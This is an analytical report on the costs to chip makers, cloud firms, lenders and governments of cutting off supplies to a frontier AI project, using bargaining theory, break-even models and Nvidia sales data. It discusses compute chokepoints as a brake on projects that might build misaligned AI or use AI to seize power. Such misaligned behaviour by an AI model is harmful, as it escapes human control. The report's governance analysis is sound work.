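# Why cutting off a valuable AI project is costly, and whether leverage over it shrinks as it grows more capable

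## What a supply cutoff is and who could impose one

A frontier AI project is an organisation, or part of one, that develops AI models at or near the best level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It writes its own training code and keeps its own models, but it usually gets most of its other inputs from other companies, which make the chips, house and power them, and provide some of the funding. (Google is a partial exception, since it designs chips and runs data centres itself.) A supply cutoff, or cutoff, is a deliberate refusal to provide one of these inputs. A withholder is any party that could refuse. It may be a supplier, a lender, a foreign government, or the host government, meaning the one with legal authority over the project's company, staff and main data centres.

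A withholder has leverage over the project if it can change what the project does by credibly threatening a cutoff. But withholders also get benefits from the project, such as revenue, taxes, military capability and useful software, and they would lose some of these by cutting it off. The question throughout is how much they would lose, and whether the loss grows as the project becomes more capable.

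### From lithography machines to finance

The supply chain starts with the machines that print circuits onto silicon using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to the think tank MacroPolo. In October 2026, ASML posted record sales of €11.7 billion and warned that it couldn't keep up with AI demand, as Euronews reported in *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026).

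The machines go to chip factories, or fabs. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and MacroPolo lists Samsung as the only other company that can make them at scale. A new fab takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fabs also need silicon wafers, light-sensitive coatings and very pure gases. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names a few large suppliers for each, including Shin-Etsu and SUMCO for wafers and Linde and Air Liquide for gases.

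An AI chip needs fast memory beside it. Three firms make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), described all three as effectively sold out, with customers reportedly offering to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. TSMC then joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging.

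Nvidia designs most AI chips. AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the others, and Broadcom co-designs Google's, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains. A project cut off by Nvidia could therefore turn to another designer, but the other designers' chips come from the same few factories. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value.

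Many companies in Asia, the United States and Mexico assemble the chips into servers, which makes assembly a poor place to attempt a cutoff. Cloud computing is the step where the project usually deals with its suppliers directly. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic's arrangements, using the company's stock-market prospectus. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has added deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. It spent years building software that spreads its work across four families of chip, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier. It has also begun leasing data centres more directly, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. The three big cloud companies are also its investors, customers and competitors.

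Many companies sell electricity, but it is hard to replace quickly. A data centre depends on its local grid, and a new American generator typically waits about five years to connect, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026). Money is easier to replace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion and was taking in more cash than it spent. A lender's refusal might therefore take some time to have an effect, though Anthropic has also committed at least $542 billion to future computing and infrastructure. Some of the possible lenders are also suppliers. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

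Akimitsu puts several of these steps on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

A single seller scores 10,000 on the index, and American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is roughly how many suppliers a buyer effectively has to choose from. The shares and index values below are Akimitsu's, mostly from 2025 market data.

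| Step | Leading suppliers | Their share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 100% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip-design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |

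Akimitsu reports large but not complete shares for two more steps in the supply chain. Taiwan hosts 92% of leading-edge chip fabrication, and one firm supplies about 86% of AI chips.

The suppliers with the fewest competitors would also find it hardest to cut off a single project. ASML sells to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies, which rent them to Anthropic and its rivals. An ASML cutoff would affect nearly every AI developer, as well as phone makers, whose chips come from the same advanced fabs. It would also be slow to take effect, because chips already in data centres would keep working. A cloud company can cut off a single customer immediately, but that customer may be able to use another provider.

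### Who can refuse, and with what power

The simplest way for a supplier to cut off a project is to not sell to it. When a product is scarce, the supplier can serve other buyers first without announcing a refusal. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". A supplier already under contract has to terminate the contract, whose terms may make that easy or ruinous. The terms SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 let either side terminate on 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Lenders can decline new loans, or call in old ones if the borrower has broken the loan terms.

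Governments mostly impose cutoffs through export licences, which require a seller to get permission before shipping. Both the United States and China have cut off supplies this way. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American controls effectively closed that market. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

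Gallium also shows why refusing to sell an input puts more pressure on a buyer than charging a high price for it. Akimitsu points out that raising an input's price raises the product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add about 0.1% to that cost, but without gallium nobody could make the chip.

Retaliation is possible at almost every step. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) stresses that no party in the chain is self-sufficient: American designers and cloud companies depend on Asian fabs, the fabs depend on foreign machines, and the machine makers depend on parts from several countries.

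A host government also has emergency powers, which it can use either to cut off a project or to keep it supplied. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted Anthropic to give the military unrestricted use of its model Claude. As Axios reported in *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), he threatened either to cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to compel it to adapt the model. A government that badly wanted a project to continue could in principle use the same law to make unwilling suppliers keep providing chips. Courts can order a supplier to stop, hold it to its contract, or strike down a government's order.

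### Cutting off inputs and banning outputs

That dispute led to the first of the two best-known government actions against an AI project in 2026. Both restricted who could buy or use the project's models, and neither ended up cutting off its supplies.

Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, citing mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain-risk designation and added, in a social media post, that no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could do any business with the company. Nvidia supplies the military and also sells chips to Anthropic, so the post taken at face value would have ended those sales, as Axios noted in *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it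 "attempted corporate murder" in a post quoted in Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026).

For five days, a host government publicly threatened one of its own leading AI companies with something close to a full input cutoff, but the restriction it then put in writing was much narrower. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* argued that the law let the Pentagon restrict only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts, and the Council on Foreign Relations likewise found no statute that authorised the wider ban. The formal letter arrived on 4 March and covered only that narrower use, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026).

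The second action came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for every customer to comply. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, explain that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order restricted access to the two models but did not take away chips, data centres or power.

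An output ban deprives the project of sales and its customers of a tool. Chip makers still get paid and the project can keep training, so the ban gives little protection to anyone who fears what the project is building. An input cutoff does slow the building, but the supplier also loses revenue, and customers probably lose service too. A government that has imposed an output ban has therefore not shown that it would accept the losses from an input cutoff.

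### Why people count on cutoffs as a brake

Some people worry that a project will build misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, or use its AI to seize power. The supply chain appeals to them because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, explains that large clusters of chips are easy to detect and count, that chips can be withheld, and that a few firms make them. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to restrict. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bases its monitoring scheme on the few factories that make the chips.

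A project's own leaders may be unable to stop it, which is also a reason to want outsiders to have that power. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to shut the company down, OpenAI and Microsoft would oppose him and might replace him with someone who "prefers to keep the money flowing". A workable plan therefore can't depend on the consent of the people running the projects. But in this example Microsoft, an outsider and a major cloud supplier, would also oppose the shutdown.

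Whether outsiders are able to stop a project is a separate question from whether they would be willing to. Most of the technical work addresses ability. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that under an international agreement governments could halt the production of new chips, because so few fabs, memory makers and lithography suppliers exist, and could cut the power to a monitored data centre from a single point. They expect hidden data centres to be the weak spot as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that countries could eventually make their own chips, and there are early signs of this. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips. Still, the case that outsiders could stop a leading American project in late 2026 is fairly strong.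 This report focuses on willingness, which is largely a matter of the legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions that Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave out of their analysis.

The worry about willingness, or the erosion claim, is that withholders become less likely to cut off a project as it grows more valuable, because they lose more by doing so. A chip maker can refuse a small customer on principle, but if that customer grows to a fifth of its sales, the chief executive might lose their job over the same refusal. An army can drop a model it uses for paperwork in a week, but will hesitate to drop one it uses to plan operations. If the claim is right, the threat of a cutoff restrains a project least when the project has become capable enough to be dangerous. The claim isn't obviously true, because a more capable project may also frighten its withholders more, and they may then accept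 a large loss to stop it. The claim also assumes that the threat of a cutoff was believable to begin with.

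## When a threat to withhold supplies is believable

A threat is credible when the party making it would have reason to carry it out if the other side ignored it. If a chip maker threatens to stop selling to its best customer, the customer can estimate what that would cost the chip maker and may conclude that it's bluffing. Economists, sociologists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with countries in mind. Their theories cover what each side stands to lose, which is most of what one needs to know to work out when a supplier would be better off carrying out its threat.

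### Dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* describes an "influence effect", in which a dominant state arranges its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. His main case was Nazi Germany, which bought much of what its smaller neighbours in southeastern Europe exported. Germany had power over them as a buyer because it could have done without any one of them, and they would have struggled to find other buyers. An AI project that buys a large share of one supplier's output may have similar power over that supplier, even though the supplier is the one that could cut it off.

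The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, put the idea in a form that covers people, companies and countries alike:

$$\text{power of A over B} = \text{dependence of B on A}$$

One party depends on another more when it cares more about what the other provides, and less when it can get that elsewhere at a reasonable cost. The project needs the supplier's chips and the supplier needs the project's money, so each has some power over the other. Emerson calls the difference between their power over each other the power advantage, and the average of their dependences the cohesion of the relationship. If a project and its supplier start out equally dependent and each comes to need the other twice as much, neither gains an advantage, but both find it harder to leave.

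Emerson also says the weaker party can improve its position by wanting the thing less, finding other sources, making itself more valuable to the stronger party, or stopping the stronger party from finding alternatives. Anthropic was finding other sources when it built software that runs on four families of chip. A project that wrote much of its cloud supplier's code would make itself more valuable to that supplier.

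These dependences change over time because people adjust. In *Interdependence in World Politics*, Keohane and Nye (2012) call the cost of a disruption before anyone has changed their policies "sensitivity", and the cost that remains after they have adjusted "vulnerability". Their example is the grain trade between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1972 to 1975. The American economy was very sensitive to this trade, since Soviet purchases sharply raised American grain prices. But the United States could store its grain, sell it more cheaply at home or give it away as food aid, while the main Soviet alternative was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. The Soviet Union was therefore more vulnerable, and the United States could use the trade in bargaining.

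A cloud company that drops an AI project might report a terrible quarter and then fill the empty data centres with other customers. It would be sensitive to the loss but not very vulnerable to it. The project's share of the company's sales doesn't show how vulnerable the company is. Keohane and Nye make the same point about American imports of bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. The United States imported about 85% of its supply, but that figure was little guide to its vulnerability without the cost of substitutes.

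They warn that the United States could use grain as a bargaining tool only as long as the groups that profited from the trade didn't control the policy. The less dependent side can still lose, they add, as the United States did in Vietnam, if the other side cares more and will put up with more pain.

### Governments and the companies they control

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that power comes from a party's position in a wider network as well as from its relationship with one other party. Many global networks have a few hubs that almost everyone has to use. One is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange payments, which connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A government with authority over a hub can shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or collect the information passing through it, which they call the panopticon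 effect. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it.

A government also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman found that the United States, acting with its allies, could watch and block payments through SWIFT. It could also make internet companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for requiring them to cut other countries off.

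Both effects matter for AI. When a government orders a chip maker to stop selling, the chip maker bears most of the lost sales, so the government may be willing to impose a cutoff that the company would never choose. And a government that can see how a project uses its computing power can better judge how dangerous the project is.

But the company will probably resist. In January 2025 Farrell's newsletter, Programmable Mutter, discussed the outgoing Biden administration's plan to ration advanced chips around the world and explained why export controls are harder to run than financial sanctions. Chip makers depend less on American licences than banks do on the dollar system, and they are more willing to lobby and to sell right up to the legal limit. No central body records shipments of goods as SWIFT records payments, and the Commerce Department bureau in charge was understaffed and had poor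 information systems. By lobbying, the company also shifts some of its loss back to the government as political damage.

### When a cutoff is worth its cost

A withholder that fears a project can compare what it expects to lose by continuing supply with what it expects to lose by stopping. Four quantities are enough for a simple version:

- *q* is the probability, in the withholder's judgement, that the project will cause serious harm.
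- *e* is the share of that risk that the cutoff would remove.
- *D* is what the withholder would lose if the harm happened.
- *C* is what the cutoff would cost the withholder.

If it keeps supplying, its expected loss from the harm is *q* × *D*. If it cuts the project off, it pays *C* for certain and still faces the part of the risk that the cutoff didn't remove. Stopping is better when

$$C + q(1-e)D < qD$$

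Subtracting the remaining risk from both sides leaves the decision rule:

$$q \times e \times D > C$$

The cost *C* has three parts. The withholder loses sales to the project, less whatever it can earn by selling the same goods to others. It loses the project's services, less whatever a rival's model can replace. And it may face lawsuits, lobbying or an angry government. In symbols,

$$C = S(1-r) + V(1-a) + L$$

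where *S* is its sales to the project, *r* is the share of that revenue it can recover by reselling, *V* is the value of the project's services to it, *a* is the share of that value it can replace, and *L* is the political and legal cost. The resale and replacement terms are there because vulnerability matters more than sensitivity. A withholder that counted only its immediate losses would overestimate *C*.

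Solving for *q* gives the break-even probability, the chance of serious harm above which the withholder does better by acting:

$$q^* = \frac{C}{e \times D}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a supplier sells $40 billion of chips a year to one project and is considering a one-year cutoff. The supplier would lose $400 billion if the harm happened, and the cutoff would remove half the risk, so *e* × *D* is $200 billion.

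| | Supplier can resell 90% | Supplier can resell 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales, net of resale | $4 billion | $28 billion |
| Lost services, net of substitutes | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Political and legal cost | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Total cost, *C* | $6 billion | $30 billion |
| Break-even probability, *q** | 3% | 15% |

A supplier that put the chance of serious harm at 10% would cut the project off if it could resell 90% of the chips, but keep selling if it could resell only 30%. The danger and the size of the sales are the same in both cases. A supplier that sold the project $5.7 billion of chips a year and could resell 30% of them would lose $4 billion by cutting it off, the same as a supplier that sold it $40 billion a year and could resell 90%.

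The table counts the full price of every unsold chip as a loss, which is right if the supplier has already made the chips. If the supplier could stop production early and save half the price of the unsold chips, the loss in the right-hand column would fall to $14 billion and the break-even probability to 8%.

The benefit of a cutoff also depends on who buys the resold chips. When AI chips are scarce, the most likely buyers are other frontier projects. If the supplier fears something particular to one project, such as its leaders using AI to seize power, selling to a rival may remove most of the risk. If it fears any model above a certain level of capability, the rival may build that model instead. Suppose *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 for this reason. A supplier that can resell 90% of its chips still loses little money by cutting off the project, but because the cutoff now does little good, its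 break-even probability is 15%, the same as for a supplier that can resell only 30%.

If *e* is low enough, the break-even probability goes above 100%. With *C* at $30 billion and *e* at 0.05, it is 150%, so the supplier would keep selling even if it were certain of the harm. The rule alone isn't enough to determine whether the erosion claim is right, because growing capability could raise *C*, *q* and *D* all at once.

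### Private losses and everyone's losses

*D* includes only the withholder's own losses. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so for a small supplier *D* can be a tiny fraction of the total damage.

Imagine a company worth $2 billion that sells specialised gases to chip factories. (These numbers are invented too.) Refusing to supply chips for a project would cost it $100 million and remove a tenth of the risk. If the harm would destroy the company, its break-even probability is

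$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 \times 2} = 50\%$$

with the amounts in billions of dollars. Now suppose the harm would cost society as a whole $10 trillion. The cutoff would also cost society more than it costs the gas company, because other businesses would lose chips and services, so let that cost be $10 billion. Society's break-even probability is

$$\frac{10}{0.1 \times 10{,}000} = 1\%$$

If the probability is between 1% and 50%, a cutoff would benefit society, but the company has no financial reason to make one. This is true even if the company isn't unusually greedy or careless.

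Making the company liable for the harm would help only a little, since it couldn't pay out more than its $2 billion. Compensation could help more. At a 5% chance of harm, the company would expect to gain $10 million from acting, so a government would have to cover $90 million of its $100 million loss. Society would expect to gain $40 billion after its own $10 billion cost.

The people who run the company would also suffer if the harm were bad enough, and they might care about that more than the share price. But if another supplier would fill the order, refusing would lose them the sale and remove almost none of the risk. A government takes more of the harm into account than a company does, although a foreign government may ignore harm outside its own borders, and a host government would also lose more of the project's benefits.

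### Who gives way in a bargain

Most disputes between a supplier and a project would probably end in a deal. Its terms depend on each side's outside option, the best it can do if the relationship ends. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out a solution for two rational, equally skilled bargainers who know each other's preferences. He assumed that they wouldn't settle for a deal if another one was better for both, that bargainers in identical positions would get identical results, and that removing options they wouldn't have chosen wouldn't change the outcome. The only deal that satisfies these conditions maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal.

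Return to the $40 billion supplier, and suppose that it has already made the chips and that they are worth $60 billion a year to the project. Call the payment *x*, the supplier's outside option *s*, and the project's outside option *p*, all in billions. The supplier gains *x* − *s* from a deal and the project gains 60 − *x* − *p*. Nash's solution maximises

$$(x-s)(60-x-p)$$

which happens when the two gains are equal:

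$$x = \frac{60+s-p}{2}$$

Suppose the project's outside option is worth $10 billion. If the supplier can resell 90% of the chips, its outside option is worth $36 billion and the predicted payment is $43 billion. If it can resell only 30% of the same chips, its outside option is worth $12 billion and the predicted payment is $31 billion. The current price is $40 billion, so the supplier with good resale prospects could ask for another $3 billion, or for safety measures that cost the project that much. The supplier with poor prospects would have to accept $9 billion less. If the project then found an alternative worth $30 billion, that supplier's payment would fall further, to $21 billion.

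This version may exaggerate the effect of outside options. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two models in which bargainers take turns making offers. In the first, they want to settle because they prefer an earlier deal, and in the second, because the talks might break down. Both models lead to Nash's solution as these pressures become very small. However, the "no deal" point is what each side gets while the dispute goes on in the first model, and what each side gets after the talks collapse in the second, as in the calculation above.

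Suppose neither side earns anything from the chips during the dispute. They would then split the $60 billion equally, and reselling would matter only if it could bring the supplier more than $30 billion. A supplier that could resell for $36 billion would insist on at least that much, while one that could resell for $12 billion would still get $30 billion. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) reports a laboratory test of the prediction that an outside option makes no difference unless the bargainer would otherwise take it. This prediction did well against the conventional one. A supplier therefore gains little from pointing to other buyers if both sides know the supplier would do better by staying with the current one.

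### Threatening a cutoff to win a concession

Sometimes a party that threatens to withhold supplies doesn't want to cut the project off, but wants something from it. That might be a higher price, access for safety inspectors or, if the party is a government, military use of the model. Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguishes two kinds of threat. In the first, the threatener would want to act anyway if the other side didn't comply, so the threat only tells the other side what to expect. In the second, acting would hurt the threatener too, and it makes the threat hoping never to carry it out.

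The $40 billion supplier could be in either position. Suppose it thinks the chance of serious harm is 5%, which makes the expected benefit of a cutoff $10 billion. If it can resell 90% of its chips, the cutoff costs only $6 billion, so it can believably threaten to stop selling unless the project accepts safety inspections. If the inspections would bring the risk down to 2%, the expected benefit of a cutoff falls to $4 billion, and the supplier is better off continuing to sell.

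The project could also pay more. If it raised its payments to $45 billion for the same chips, the supplier would give up $9 billion by reselling them for $36 billion. The total cost of a cutoff would rise to $11 billion, and the supplier would keep selling even though the risk had not changed. A rich enough project can therefore pay a sincerely worried supplier to keep selling.

If the supplier can resell only 30% of its chips, a cutoff costs it $30 billion and leaves it $20 billion worse off. The supplier could still make the same demand and might get its inspections without cutting off supplies, but only if the project believed the threat. A project that knows these numbers would refuse, expecting the supplier to back down.

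Schelling argues that to make a threat believable, the threatener has to change its own incentives beforehand, where the other side can see it. It can stake its reputation on carrying out the threat, so that backing down would weaken its later threats. It can also sign a contract with a third party that makes backing down expensive, or hand the decision to an agent who wouldn't be hurt by the cutoff. For example, a chip maker might agree with its government to suspend deliveries automatically if a project failed a safety test, and to pay a penalty larger than the lost sales if it delivered anyway. The project would then have the last chance to avoid the cutoff. Schelling also notes that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than its target, as when the driver of a new car threatens to hit an old one.

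The project can use similar methods. According to Schelling, the best defence is to act before anyone makes the threat, because a threat can't deter what has already happened. A project that fears that a supplier will object to a large training run could finish the run first. It could also commit publicly to refusing the supplier's demands, or spread the possible losses among investors and customers so that a cutoff hurts it less.

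Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic was a threat meant to win a concession, since punishing the company would not have given him unrestricted use of Claude. He then retreated to a narrower restriction, which fits Schelling's account of a threat that would also hurt whoever carries it out. But the law probably limited him as well, so the episode doesn't clearly support the theory.

A cutoff meant to prevent harm works by taking away chips, computing or power, whether or not the project believes the threat. Announcing it early may even backfire by giving the project time to stockpile. Anyone relying on cutoffs to restrain dangerous AI therefore needs to know whether the withholder would still act after the project had refused every demand. The break-even probability is the right test of that, unless the withholder has already bound itself to act.

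### What the rule leaves out

People don't always decide by expected losses. A chief executive might refuse to back down because doing so would be humiliating, or might keep supplying a friend. Pride can make a threat more believable, and Schelling points out that someone who seems eager enough for revenge may not need any other commitment. Pride can also keep a dispute going after both sides would do better to stop.

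The rule treats law as a cost, but a court order or an export ban can take the decision away from the supplier. If a judge orders a supplier to keep delivering, the supplier's view of the risk hardly matters. Under an export ban, the supplier has to stop even if it thinks the project is harmless, and the government's break-even probability is the one that matters.

Retaliation is hard to include in *C* because it may take a different form from the original dispute. Keohane and Nye cite the American embargo on Japan in 1940–41, which Japan answered by attacking Pearl Harbor and the Philippines.

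Mistakes are also likely, because nobody has a good way to measure *q*. The supplier's accountants can estimate the lost sales closely, but its advisers might put the chance of serious harm anywhere from 1% to 30%, a range that includes a break-even probability of 15%. If the supplier acts and nothing bad happens, it may never learn whether it prevented a disaster or lost $30 billion for nothing. A company that has to explain the loss to shareholders will probably want much better evidence than the rule requires. Each side can also misjudge how firmly the other is committed, and then the cutoff happens even though neither wanted it.

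Waiting for better evidence is often sensible, but a later cutoff may remove less of the risk because the project keeps the chips it has already received. If the supplier that can resell 30% of its chips waits a year and *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, its break-even probability doubles from 15% to 30%. The supplier would then keep selling even if new evidence had raised its estimate of the danger from 10% to 25% over that year.

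## How much chip makers depend on a few AI buyers

How much a chip maker would lose from a cutoff depends mainly on how much it sells to the project and how much of that it could sell to someone else. Stock-market filings help in estimating sales to the project, because American companies have to report when a single customer provides 10% or more of their revenue. However, the filings usually don't name the customer, which often isn't the company that ends up using the chips. Estimating how much the chip maker could sell elsewhere requires looking at how scarce the chips are.

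### What Nvidia reports

Nvidia's largest customer now provides a smaller share of its revenue than a year earlier, but more money. For the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported sales of $96.2 billion, of which one unnamed customer provided 16%, or about $15 billion. In the same quarter a year earlier, the largest customer provided 23%, which was only about $11 billion because Nvidia's total sales were about half as large. Over the six months to 26 July 2026, three customers provided 16%, 15% and 13% of sales, or about $78 billion in total.

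All of these are direct customers, meaning they buy from Nvidia itself. Some are cloud companies or AI developers, but many are distributors or manufacturers that build the chips into servers and sell them on. Nvidia calls companies that buy its chips through these intermediaries "indirect customers."

A direct customer's share of sales can change a lot without any change in who uses the chips. Nvidia listed three customers above 10% for the half-year but only one for the second quarter, so at least two of the three must have dropped below 10% in that quarter. Given their half-year totals, those two must have provided more than a third of first-quarter sales. Their purchases fell by roughly $10 billion or more between the two quarters, while Nvidia's total sales grew by 18%.

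Nvidia's orders from its biggest buyers most likely fell by $10 billion because the cloud companies began buying more of their chips through Taiwanese server makers, so the drop is weak evidence that Nvidia can easily do without those buyers. Over the same two quarters, its sales to customers with headquarters in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, and its sales to the largest cloud companies rose too. Nvidia's *Segment Information* estimated that 76% of the data-centre revenue it received from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

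Nvidia also breaks down its data-centre sales by type of user, which gives a better idea of who the real buyers are. In the quarter to 25 October, it sold $115.8 billion of products, including $107.6 billion for data centres. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, accounted for $60.1 billion (56%) of the data-centre sales, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

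Hyperscalers' true share of demand is probably higher, because they also rent capacity from smaller "AI clouds", whose chips Nvidia counts outside the hyperscale group. Companies can also change groups. In the second quarter, Nvidia moved one into the hyperscale group because its business model had changed.

### From Nvidia to an AI developer

Suppose a chip is used to train a model at OpenAI. TSMC makes the processor and packages it with memory from SK Hynix. Nvidia sells the chip to a Taiwanese server maker such as Foxconn (Hon Hai), which builds it into a rack and sells the rack to Microsoft. Microsoft installs the rack in a data centre and rents it to OpenAI. Nvidia records a sale to a customer in Taiwan and, in its breakdown by customer type, a sale to a hyperscaler. If Microsoft had instead rented the rack from CoreWeave, Nvidia would have counted the sale in the group that includes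 AI clouds, even though OpenAI was still the user.

OpenAI may rent from several clouds at once, so its demand can be large without making any one of Nvidia's customers look unusual. Nvidia estimates, without giving a percentage, that one "AI research and deployment company" (OpenAI's description of itself) contributed "a meaningful amount" of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Demand may also be spreading across more labs. In August, Nvidia quoted Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, as saying that a single lab had driven the build-out a year earlier and that several were driving it now.

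The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, used above for suppliers, can also measure concentration among buyers. Nvidia's three largest direct customers in the first half contribute 256, 225 and 169 points, for a total of 650. The other 56% of sales went to customers with less than 10% each. These would add almost nothing if they were all tiny, and at most about 536 points if five were just under 10% and one was at 6%. The index is therefore between 650 and 1,186, the same as if Nvidia had about 8 to 15 customers of equal size.

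Now suppose one AI developer rents a fraction *f* of the chips that each direct customer bought. Counting it as a separate buyer changes the index from *H* to

$$H' = 10{,}000 f^2 + (1-f)^2 H$$

| | Lowest possible index | Highest possible index |
|---|---|---|
| Direct customers, as reported | 650 | 1,186 |
| One developer behind 10% of demand | 627 | 1,061 |
| One developer behind 25% of demand | 991 | 1,292 |

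The developer shares of 25% and 10% are invented. The correction makes Nvidia's sales look more concentrated at 25% but less concentrated at 10%, because it takes sales away from the big direct customers and a 10% buyer is too small to offset that. The correction raises the index only if the developer accounts for more than about 12% of demand at the low end of the range, or 21% at the high end. The calculation is also incomplete because it still treats server makers as the users of the remaining chips.

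Even if one developer accounts for 25% of Nvidia's sales, the index stays well under 1,800, the threshold for high concentration. But refusing to supply that developer would put a quarter of Nvidia's sales at risk, however many other buyers it has.

Indirect demand also makes it harder for a chip maker to refuse supply. If a developer rents Nvidia chips from four clouds, Nvidia can't cut the developer off by declining to sell to it. Nvidia would have to get all four clouds to stop renting to the developer, perhaps by threatening their own supplies, and would risk a quarrel with some of its largest customers over chips they use for many other purposes.

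### Reselling in a shortage and in a glut

Losing a large customer matters less if other buyers are waiting, and in late 2026 there is a queue for AI chips. On its August earnings call, Nvidia (2026) forecast that sales would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, the year to January 2028, and said supply was the limit. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* reported that customers' own forecasts pointed to sales doubling. The same week, according to CIO Dive, Amazon's cloud business agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia chips. Nvidia's stock of finished goods had fallen since January and would have lasted less than four weeks at the rate it was selling. High-bandwidth memory was also scarce. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Nvidia raised its fiscal 2028 forecast in November. The increase suggests that Nvidia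 had found more supply and still expected to sell it.

The August forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much of a refused buyer's allocation Nvidia could resell. If Nvidia meets its target for the current quarter, its sales this fiscal year will come to about $424 billion. If supply allows sales to grow 70% next year, to $720 billion, but demand is enough to double them, to $847 billion, buyers will want about $127 billion of chips that Nvidia can't supply. The estimate assumes that Nvidia would give each buyer 85% of what it wants, then refuse one buyer entirely.

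| Refused buyer's share of demand | Its purchases if not refused | Sales Nvidia would lose | Share resold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $72 billion | none | 100% |
| 16% | $115 billion | $8 billion | 93% |
| 25% | $180 billion | $85 billion | 53% |
| 40% | $288 billion | $212 billion | 26% |

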